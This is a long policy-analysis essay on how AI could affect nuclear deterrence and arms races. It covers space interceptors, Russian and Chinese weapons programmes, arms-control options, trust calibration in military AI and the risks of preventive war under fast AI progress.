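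AI could help by shortening the release time. Halving it to 15 seconds would extend an interceptor's reach against the faster missile from 280 to 340 kilometers and reduce the number of interceptors needed by about a third. The rival gains more than that from a faster missile. Stein and colleagues add that 15 seconds would leave practically no time for anyone to decide whether to fire. The system might attack a peaceful space launch, or China might use up the interceptors by launching cheap rockets that look like missiles.

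Even with Pimpale's tenfold saving, expanding this design would cost far more than adding the missiles it would have to stop. CBO expects launches to make up less than 5 percent of the cost of the space interceptors, so AI could potentially reduce most of the cost. But if AI cut the price of everything except launch by 90 percent, the interceptors would still cost roughly $100 billion over 20 years. Engaging ten more missiles from the same area at the same moment would take about twice as many satellites, while the missiles would cost $420 million at Moric's price.

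In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They also doubt that smaller attacks could be stopped. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads and sophisticated countermeasures, and a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. In Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026), two MIT researchers criticize proposals to also use space interceptors later in a missile's flight, because the missile will have released its decoys by then.

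Russia and China may build more weapons in response to Golden Dome even if their own engineers agree with these assessments. CBO expects that both could already overwhelm its notional system, but that they might enlarge their arsenals anyway to make sure they always can.

### Poseidon and Sarmat

In November 2015 Russian television briefly showed a slide describing a nuclear-powered underwater drone called Status-6, now known as Poseidon. Most Western observers concluded that the leak was deliberate. According to the slide, the drone could travel up to 10,000 kilometers and would carry a huge warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn interpret the drone as a response to American missile defenses and to American weapons that threaten Russia's nuclear forces. Moric says the Golden Dome missile defense couldn't stop it.

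The drone needs AI because it would be out of radio contact underwater and would have to avoid defenses by itself. This is good evidence that AI made the weapon more practical, but not that Russia built it out of fear of American AI. The United States had left the treaty limiting missile defenses 13 years before the slide appeared, and that withdrawal is a more obvious cause. Russia also seems to have wanted the drone to be seen, which suggests that it was seeking prestige, or at least attention.

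Poseidon is also easy to misread. At 100 kilometers per hour, the speed that Geist and Lohn think likely, a 10,000-kilometer journey would take about four days. A weapon that slow is much better suited to retaliation than to a surprise attack, yet some in the West saw it as a doomsday machine.

Sarmat, a large silo-based missile, is more closely linked to tracking. Early this century, Russia planned to scrap its heavy silo missiles and rely more on mobile ones. Geist and Lohn think worries about the survival of the mobile missiles helped change that plan. If so, Russia responded to the risk that its mobile missiles might be found by keeping a force whose location is already known. Russia plans to deploy Sarmat in 62 silos. If each missile carries ten warheads, an attacker using two warheads per silo could destroy 620 warheads with 124. Russia would therefore be under pressure to fire the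 missiles before they were hit.

Russia has other reasons to build Sarmat. The missile replaces the aging Soviet SS-18, and Vladimir Putin has suggested that it could approach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding much of the American warning and defense network. Russia conducted the missile's second successful test in May 2026, after several failures. Fear of AI may have contributed to the decision to build it, since better tracking with AI could help expose mobile launchers, but precise weapons and missile defenses would justify the same missile without AI.

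### China's expansion and the end of New START

China is enlarging its arsenal faster than any other country. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* estimates that China has about 620 warheads. By January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields in the north, and it may have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of either country's current stockpile.

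The three fields contain about 320 silos, so an attacker using two warheads on each would need about 640 to destroy them all. Building silos makes sense for a state that doubts its mobile launchers can stay hidden, because it no longer has to rely on hiding alone. It makes equal sense for a state worried about accurate missiles or interceptors. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, has said that China built the silos to upset American force planning. China may also have wanted the status of a great power.

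Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that Russia and China both appeared to believe the United States was using AI to threaten their retaliatory forces. They describe an intense debate in Russia's military press about the country's vulnerabilities, but offer less detail about China. Perry World House still regarded China's motives as uncertain in November 2026. It is therefore plausible that AI influenced the build-up, but the evidence is weak. The silos are inconclusive because China might have built them for any of these reasons.

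The United States and Russia no longer limit their nuclear forces by treaty. Until it expired in February 2026, New START capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, under rules that counted each bomber as one warhead. Perry World House says they did not extend the limits mainly because of the war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the existing arsenal is large enough now that China is expanding its own. According to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, each country stockpiles between 3,700 and 4,400 warheads, with more than 1,700 deployed. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world's military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in 2025, to 9,745. That increase is modest, but without the treaty, planners on both sides have to allow for much larger ones.

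### When more than two states compete

Six states had nuclear weapons during most of the later Cold War, and five of them regarded the Soviet Union as their main enemy. Today's rivalries overlap. The United States plans against Russia and China, China against the United States, Russia and India, and India against China and Pakistan. A weapon or tracking system meant for one rival can therefore alarm another. Russia and China, for example, worry about American efforts to track North Korea's launchers.

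Space interceptors are a particularly clear case because satellites covering North Korea would also pass over China. A constellation that protects against launches from all of North Korea has to cover latitudes up to 42.9 degrees north. China's northernmost silo field lies at 42.45 degrees, so the constellation would cover all three fields. Chinese missiles probably burn for about 190 seconds, which lets each interceptor reach them from farther away. On Stein and colleagues' geometry, a constellation sized for four fast-burning North Korean missiles could engage about 20 Chinese ones.

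Twenty is few compared with China's hundreds of missiles, but it would matter a great deal to a Chinese planner who expects a first strike to destroy 90 percent of 300 missiles, leaving 30. China might respond by building more missiles. India could react to those, and Pakistan to India's reaction, although the original satellites had nothing to do with South Asia.

Matching rivals is also much harder with three large powers than with two. Suppose the United States, Russia and China each start with 1,000 warheads. The United States wants as many as the other two combined, and each of them wants as many as the United States. If the United States builds up to 2,000 and the others follow, the United States then needs 4,000, and no level satisfies all three. States that wanted only enough surviving weapons to retaliate could escape this race, but they would need to be confident about how many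 would survive.

The Arms Control Association says all three are upgrading their arsenals to close perceived gaps in deterrence while racing to bring AI into their forces. This overlap does not show that AI is driving the build-up. France also plans to enlarge its arsenal, and President Macron says the reason is the security of other European countries.

### Intelligence that reassures

Better intelligence could also reduce the number of launchers a state needs. In the example of the state that needs 50 surviving launchers, learning that it would actually lose 60 percent would let it cut its force from 500 to 125. Earlier warning of an attack might also let it keep fewer launchers. Suppose only launchers away from their garrisons would survive. If a fifth are usually away, the state needs 250 for 50 to survive a surprise attack. It needs only 63 if it trusts that it would see preparations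 early enough to disperse four-fifths.

Geist and Lohn also apply the argument to alliances. The United States has kept a large arsenal partly to convince its allies that it would defend them, a task the British defense minister Denis Healey thought much harder than deterring the Russians. If AI made it difficult to prepare an attack in secret, and the allies could see the intelligence for themselves, a smaller arsenal might be enough to convince them. A smaller American arsenal would look less threatening to Russia, which could then reduce its own.

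This would require what Geist and Lohn call "fortuitous conditions". All sides need equivalent access to intelligence, since the weaker side would otherwise feel exposed and become more suspicious. The rivals' intentions must be benign, because accurate intelligence about a state that plans to attack is not reassuring. Officials also need good grounds for trusting the whole system, including the parts that don't use AI.

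Equal access may be the hardest condition to meet. An image showing that a rival's launchers are not preparing to fire may also show where they are, so intelligence that reassures a state can also make its rival's launchers more vulnerable. States could reduce this problem by sharing launcher counts and signs of unusual activity but not exact locations. They would still face deception, because a rival can hide extra launchers and display decoys. The argument is therefore most convincing for states that already have tolerable relations, which are not the states most likely to race.

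### Limits on satellites, interceptors and launchers

Participants in RAND's workshops doubted that governments could control military AI as they have controlled nuclear technology. Some AI researchers suggested limiting advanced chips, because only a few factories make them, but many others were skeptical. Most participants at the Arlington meeting thought arms control for AI itself was impractical or undesirable. They could imagine it requiring measures as extreme as interning AI researchers.

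The equipment that AI needs is easier to monitor than the software. Other countries can see the rocket that launches a radar satellite, and the satellite then passes over them every day. Deployment limits, such as keeping certain missiles a set distance from mobile launchers, also cover things inspectors can observe.

Limits on interceptors are also useful because small violations would achieve little. CBO's design needs about 780 satellites for each missile it can engage. A state that secretly kept 100 extra interceptors in orbit would gain almost nothing, and one that kept several thousand would have trouble hiding them. By contrast, a single hidden copy of a tracking program could be as useful as the original.

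Telling satellites apart would be harder than counting them. A satellite carrying an interceptor might look like one carrying communications equipment, so inspectors might have to examine some before launch. Radar satellites that map floods can also look for missile launchers. A treaty could limit how many pass over a region or how often, but commercial operators would have to accept the limit too.

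Better software would also gradually weaken any numerical limit. An interceptor whose release time falls from 30 to 15 seconds covers almost 50 percent more area against the fast-burning missile, so 1,000 improved interceptors would cover nearly as much area as 1,500 old ones. Governments would need to review the limits regularly, or set them low enough that such improvements didn't matter. AI could help with verification, for instance by comparing satellite images of silo fields with the numbers states declare.

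A political obstacle, according to Pimpale, is that a country with a large lead in AI has little reason to accept a treaty that mainly helps its rivals. In this view, arms control has worked only when both sides made similar sacrifices. The expense of Golden Dome may still give Washington a reason to bargain, since it could offer to limit interceptors it may never be able to afford in exchange for limits on Russia's Sarmat missile or China's silos. Moscow and Beijing would have to decide how much to concede for limits on a missile defense that might not work.

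## How the danger changes as AI improves

Better software would weaken treaty limits, and it would also improve warning and tracking. A warning program that gives frequent false alarms in its first year might be reliable by its fifth, and a tracking program that finds a third of a rival's launchers might later find nearly all of them.

Participants in RAND's workshops agreed that the most dangerous periods would come immediately after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking launchers or advising on escalation. Geist and Lohn call this the "break-in period", when errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. Later, the system should become more reliable, or its users should learn its limits. Eventually it would make fewer mistakes than people and help prevent war.

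Geist and Lohn think this improvement is reasonable to expect if states develop the main abilities in peacetime, because they can then keep refining a system after they could first have fielded it. A state at war might field the system without that further refinement.

### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz adds that the danger depends on what people believe about the system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* divides the life of a new technology into three stages.

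| Stage | What people expect of the system | Error that dominates | Example in a nuclear force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | More than it can do | Accepting wrong outputs | Officers believe a false alarm |
| Trust gap | Less than it can do | Rejecting correct outputs | Officers ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm |
| Calibration | About what it can do | Neither, though the system still makes mistakes | Officers know which outputs to double-check |

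Horowitz considers overconfidence the most dangerous of these conditions for nuclear stability, which fits the workshops' view. But early enthusiasm does little harm if the technology performs so badly that militaries never field it.

Distrust also has drawbacks. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. About a decade ago, soldiers who call in air strikes told researchers that they preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. Suppose people misjudge 6 percent of alarms and a program misjudges 3 percent. If an accident leads commanders to return 30 percent of the decisions to people, the overall error rate rises by 0.9 percentage points.

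A little too much doubt may still be useful in early warning, where Horowitz suggests it could hedge against automation bias. This makes most sense for a state with submarines at sea, because it can still retaliate if it dismisses a real warning.

The three stages are a conceptual model, and there is hardly any evidence yet of how militaries will use AI in nuclear forces. Some technologies skip the early disappointment. Expectations of MP3 and DVD players, for example, rose roughly as fast as the products improved. Horowitz finds that this tends to happen when a technology improves slowly and steadily, which does not describe AI in 2026 well.

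### What it takes to produce a peak

Simple arithmetic shows what the workshops' claim assumes. The share of all decisions exposed to a system's errors is the share in which people rely on it multiplied by its error rate. If reliance rises from 10 to 50 to 90 percent while the error rate falls from 10 to 5 to 1 percent, exposure goes from 1 to 2.5 to 0.9 percent. Exposure rises in the middle period because people rely on the system five times as much while its error rate only halves.

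Other error rates produce no peak, even with the same growth in reliance.

| Error rate in the three periods | Exposure at 10% reliance | Exposure at 50% reliance | Exposure at 90% reliance | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.9% | Peak in the middle |
| 10%, 1.5%, 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | 0.45% | Falls throughout |
| 10%, 8%, 6% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 5.4% | Rises throughout |

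Exposure rises whenever reliance grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Since reliance can't exceed 100 percent, further improvement must reduce exposure once people use the system for nearly everything. The claim that exposure peaks therefore assumes that reliance at first grows faster than the error rate falls, and that the error rate keeps falling afterward. Cautious commanders could prevent the early rise. Exposure might never fall if progress stalled while reliance kept growing.

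Reliance can also grow for reasons unrelated to the system's quality. Some of RAND's participants could easily imagine becoming comfortable with computer advice on nuclear war. The difference seemed to be generational, so reliance may grow as younger officers take over. War could raise it more abruptly. If reliance jumped from 10 to 90 percent before the error rate fell, exposure would rise from 1 to 9 percent, which is why the peacetime condition matters so much.

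The calculation so far leaves out the mistakes people make when they decide for themselves. The table's first set of error rates can be used to include them. If people get 2 percent of these decisions wrong, the total share of wrong decisions rises from 2 percent before the system arrives to 2.8 and then 3.5 percent, then falls to 1.1 percent. If people get 12 percent wrong, the total falls at every step, from 12 to 11.8, 8.5 and 2.1 percent. So in this simple model, total errors rise before they fall only if people start relying on the system while it is still worse than they are.

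### Good in ordinary times, bad in a crisis

An AI system can make fewer errors than people overall but more in a crisis, when errors are most dangerous. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 assessments, 990 are routine and 10 take place in a crisis. If people get 2 percent of the routine assessments and 10 percent of the crisis assessments wrong, they make about 21 errors, one of them in the crisis. If an AI system gets 0.5 percent of the routine assessments and 40 percent of the crisis assessments wrong, it makes about nine errors, but four of them are in the crisis.

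Peacetime records would show the software making a quarter as many errors as people. If officers' trust matched that record, it would be accurate only for ordinary days, even though they would seem to have reached the calibrated stage. Horowitz warns that algorithms make unpredictable errors in situations their training did not cover. With each quiet year, officers would have more reason to rely on the software but would learn nothing about how it behaves in a crisis. The danger could then grow for decades without reaching a peak.

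A government could plan to hand decisions back to people when a crisis begins. But those people would have had little practice, and someone would have to recognize the crisis early enough to make the switch.

### When improvement threatens a rival

The workshops' claim covers both advice on escalation and the tracking of launchers, but greater accuracy affects them differently. A more accurate warning system causes fewer false alarms, while more accurate tracking lets an attacker destroy more of the weapons a rival would need to retaliate. If a rival has 200 launchers and the software lets an attacker find and destroy 50 percent of them, 100 survive. At 90 percent, 20 survive, and at 99 percent, 2 do. Rivals may misunderstand the tracking system less often as it matures, but only because they are now right to fear it.

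A country that uses AI for both purposes may therefore have no single peak of danger. Suppose the danger from false alarms falls from 4 to 2 to 1 on an arbitrary scale, while the danger from tracking rises from 1 to 2 to 4. The total goes from 5 to 4 and back to 5, so the middle period is the safest.

One country's progress in tracking can also bring another country's warning system into its riskiest period. A country that fears for its launchers may adopt launch on warning, and it then depends much more on its warning software, whether or not that software has improved.

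### Rivals at different stages, and upgrades that never stop

Two rivals are both at risk from whichever has the worse warning system. If one has a 0.1 percent chance per year of a serious false alarm and the other has a 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one is about 2.1 percent. Perfecting the better system would reduce that only to 2 percent. The leading country therefore has a selfish reason to help improve its rival's warning system, as Schelling suggested long before AI. Without such help, the lagging country may field unready software to keep up. The risky early years of using a new system also may not overlap between the two countries, so three such years in each could mean six years of risk for both.

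Upgrades create a similar problem within one country. Testers need 3,000 reports to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong and uncaught, which would take 300 days at ten reports a day. If a new version arrives every six months, they will have to restart the count after only about 1,800 reports, enough to show a rate below roughly one in 600.

Commanders don't have to relearn an AI's weaknesses from scratch after each update, because many carry over from one version to the next. An unfamiliar new version can also be safer than a familiar old one if it makes far fewer errors. But commanders would have to know the new error rate in advance, and updates sometimes make a model worse in ways its developers didn't intend.

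An accident soon after an upgrade could also turn officials against AI as a whole. Horowitz calls this "adoption backsliding" and thinks it may have helped cause earlier collapses in funding for AI research. Officials overseeing nuclear forces could swing between overconfidence and distrust several times without settling on a level of trust that matches the AI's reliability.

### Could the middle stage last only months?

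RAND's study looked ahead to 2040, which left plenty of time for learning. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects much faster change. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI could still have an important weakness, but it would be near the upper end of intermediate AI.

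The main evidence Lifland and colleagues give is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, they calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

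A forecast that changes this quickly is a poor basis for a schedule. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August, and the sharp revision followed in November. But all three updates moved the dates earlier, and older forecasts were also too slow. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected a machine to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, with answers ranging from about 15 to 85, but AI was settling famous conjectures nine years later.

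The middle stage could last longer because armed forces take time to absorb new technology. Perry World House argues that how fast AI improves matters less than how fast militaries can absorb it, because most of the advantage comes from building a new ability into training, doctrine and routines. Winter-Levy made a similar point to 80,000 Hours about a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. A military that wanted to use such AI in a first strike would still have to test it, rewrite its doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps with no room for error.

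Both arguments can be right, since one is about laboratories and the other about armies, and nuclear forces might go on using fallible software for years after laboratories had something much better. That gap would be dangerous, because a rival can't see which version a military has installed and may assume it is the most advanced. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, as part of American state power. A rival's fear may therefore grow as laboratories' AI improves, while the systems in use become safer only as fast as the military can replace them.

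Militaries also adopt some technologies quickly. A missile defense takes years to build, but an analyst can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo spread through ordinary intelligence channels.

### What a short stage would leave no time for

Winter-Levy thinks it is critical to compare how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. Suppose one country needs a year to field a better tracking system, and its rival needs three years to build decoys and change how its launchers operate. If both start at once, the rival is exposed for two years. If AI cuts the first country's year to three months, the rival is exposed for two years and nine months. Crews can hang nets and change routes within weeks, but designing and building a new class of submarine usually takes more than a decade.

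States can shorten this period of exposure by preparing early. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prepare defenses against fast-changing AI-enabled weapons whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Lalwani, in the same interview as Winter-Levy, recommends bringing AI specialists into nuclear policy and searching nuclear systems for weaknesses now. These steps would be worth taking even if the November forecast is wrong.

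One advantage of a short middle stage is that states would spend less time depending on immature systems. A 1 percent annual risk of war adds up to almost 10 percent over ten years, compared with 3 percent for a single year at 3 percent. Horowitz reasons that fast progress might reduce accidents by making software reliable sooner, and that very slow progress might also reduce them by convincing militaries that the software isn't ready. The risk of accidents is greatest in between, when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system but its safety problems remain unsolved. But fast progress would also bring forward the day when tracking threatens a rival's ability to retaliate, so a short transition is safer only if what follows is stable.

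### Acting before a rival pulls ahead

A state that expects to lose its deterrent may decide to act while it still has one. It only has to believe that waiting will leave it much weaker, whereas in the earlier model of reciprocal fear it had to believe that its rival was about to strike.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses two imaginary countries to show why states would normally do better to bargain than to fight. Suppose Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville in a war over spoils worth 100. Both gain if Weakville hands over 80 without fighting. Weakville then keeps 20, whereas war would give it a 20 percent chance of winning 100, minus 5 in losses from fighting, for an expected value of only 15.

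Now suppose Strongland is developing AI that will cut Weakville's chance of winning a war from 20 to 2 percent. Strongland can promise to keep leaving Weakville 20 percent of what they are disputing, but once it has the AI, nothing will stop it from demanding all but 2 percent. If Weakville cares mainly about what it will have in the long run, it does better by fighting now. Both countries may understand the situation perfectly and still fight, because Strongland cannot guarantee that it will keep its promise.

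Nuclear weapons make an early attack much less attractive. If war would do 50 in damage to Weakville instead of 5, fighting is worth −30, which is worse than even the poor future. Attacking early then makes sense only if Weakville thinks it can keep the war small or fears losing something far more valuable than the spoils, such as its existence.

Some writers take seriously the possibility that either the leading country in AI or its rivals might attack early. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that China and Russia would rationally see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence if it could plausibly break deterrence. They might attack it with conventional weapons or hacking and expect the war to stay limited, which makes an attack more tempting than if it had to be nuclear. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country with AI powerful enough to win a war might attack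 before its rivals develop the same.

Cold War history shows that the temptation to strike preventively is real, but that governments can resist it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both rivals built nuclear arsenals.

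*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China and the United States would probably not attack a nuclear-armed rival over something as seemingly harmless as training software. Policymakers may dismiss the whole idea as science fiction, and bombing data centers might not stop the program. But an attack becomes more likely if the rival's AI is clearly improving itself rapidly. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. That uncertainty should discourage both sides from deliberately starting a war, but it could also make each increasingly suspicious of the other.

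Patell and Guest identify three things a rival might doubt: that AI can give any country decisive superiority, that the United States is on course to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival puts these at 50, 40 and 30 percent, each assuming the ones before it are true, it sees a 6 percent chance that the United States will threaten its survival in this way. Clear evidence of accelerating AI might raise the first two to 90 percent, which would raise the combined chance to about 24 percent. The rival may also expect any American lead to be temporary. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training such AI, which would make an early attack less necessary.

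Washington could try to lower the rival's third estimate by showing restraint. Cutting it from 30 to 10 percent would reduce the total from 24 to about 8 percent. But an aggressive government would make the same promises and break them once it was strong enough, and a sincere one might lose the next election. Patell and Guest nevertheless think restraint could work under realistic uncertainty, because it only has to reassure the rival enough that waiting looks better than war.

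A frightened state also has options short of attacking. Goldstein and Salib imagine nuclear forces that launch automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded message to stop them. They add that a weaker state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile and ruin the climate for everyone. Either threat might restore deterrence against a country whose AI could find launchers or intercept missiles. But a state that expected to lose its deterrent within a year would have to set up its automatic launch system in a hurry, and one missed message could start a war.
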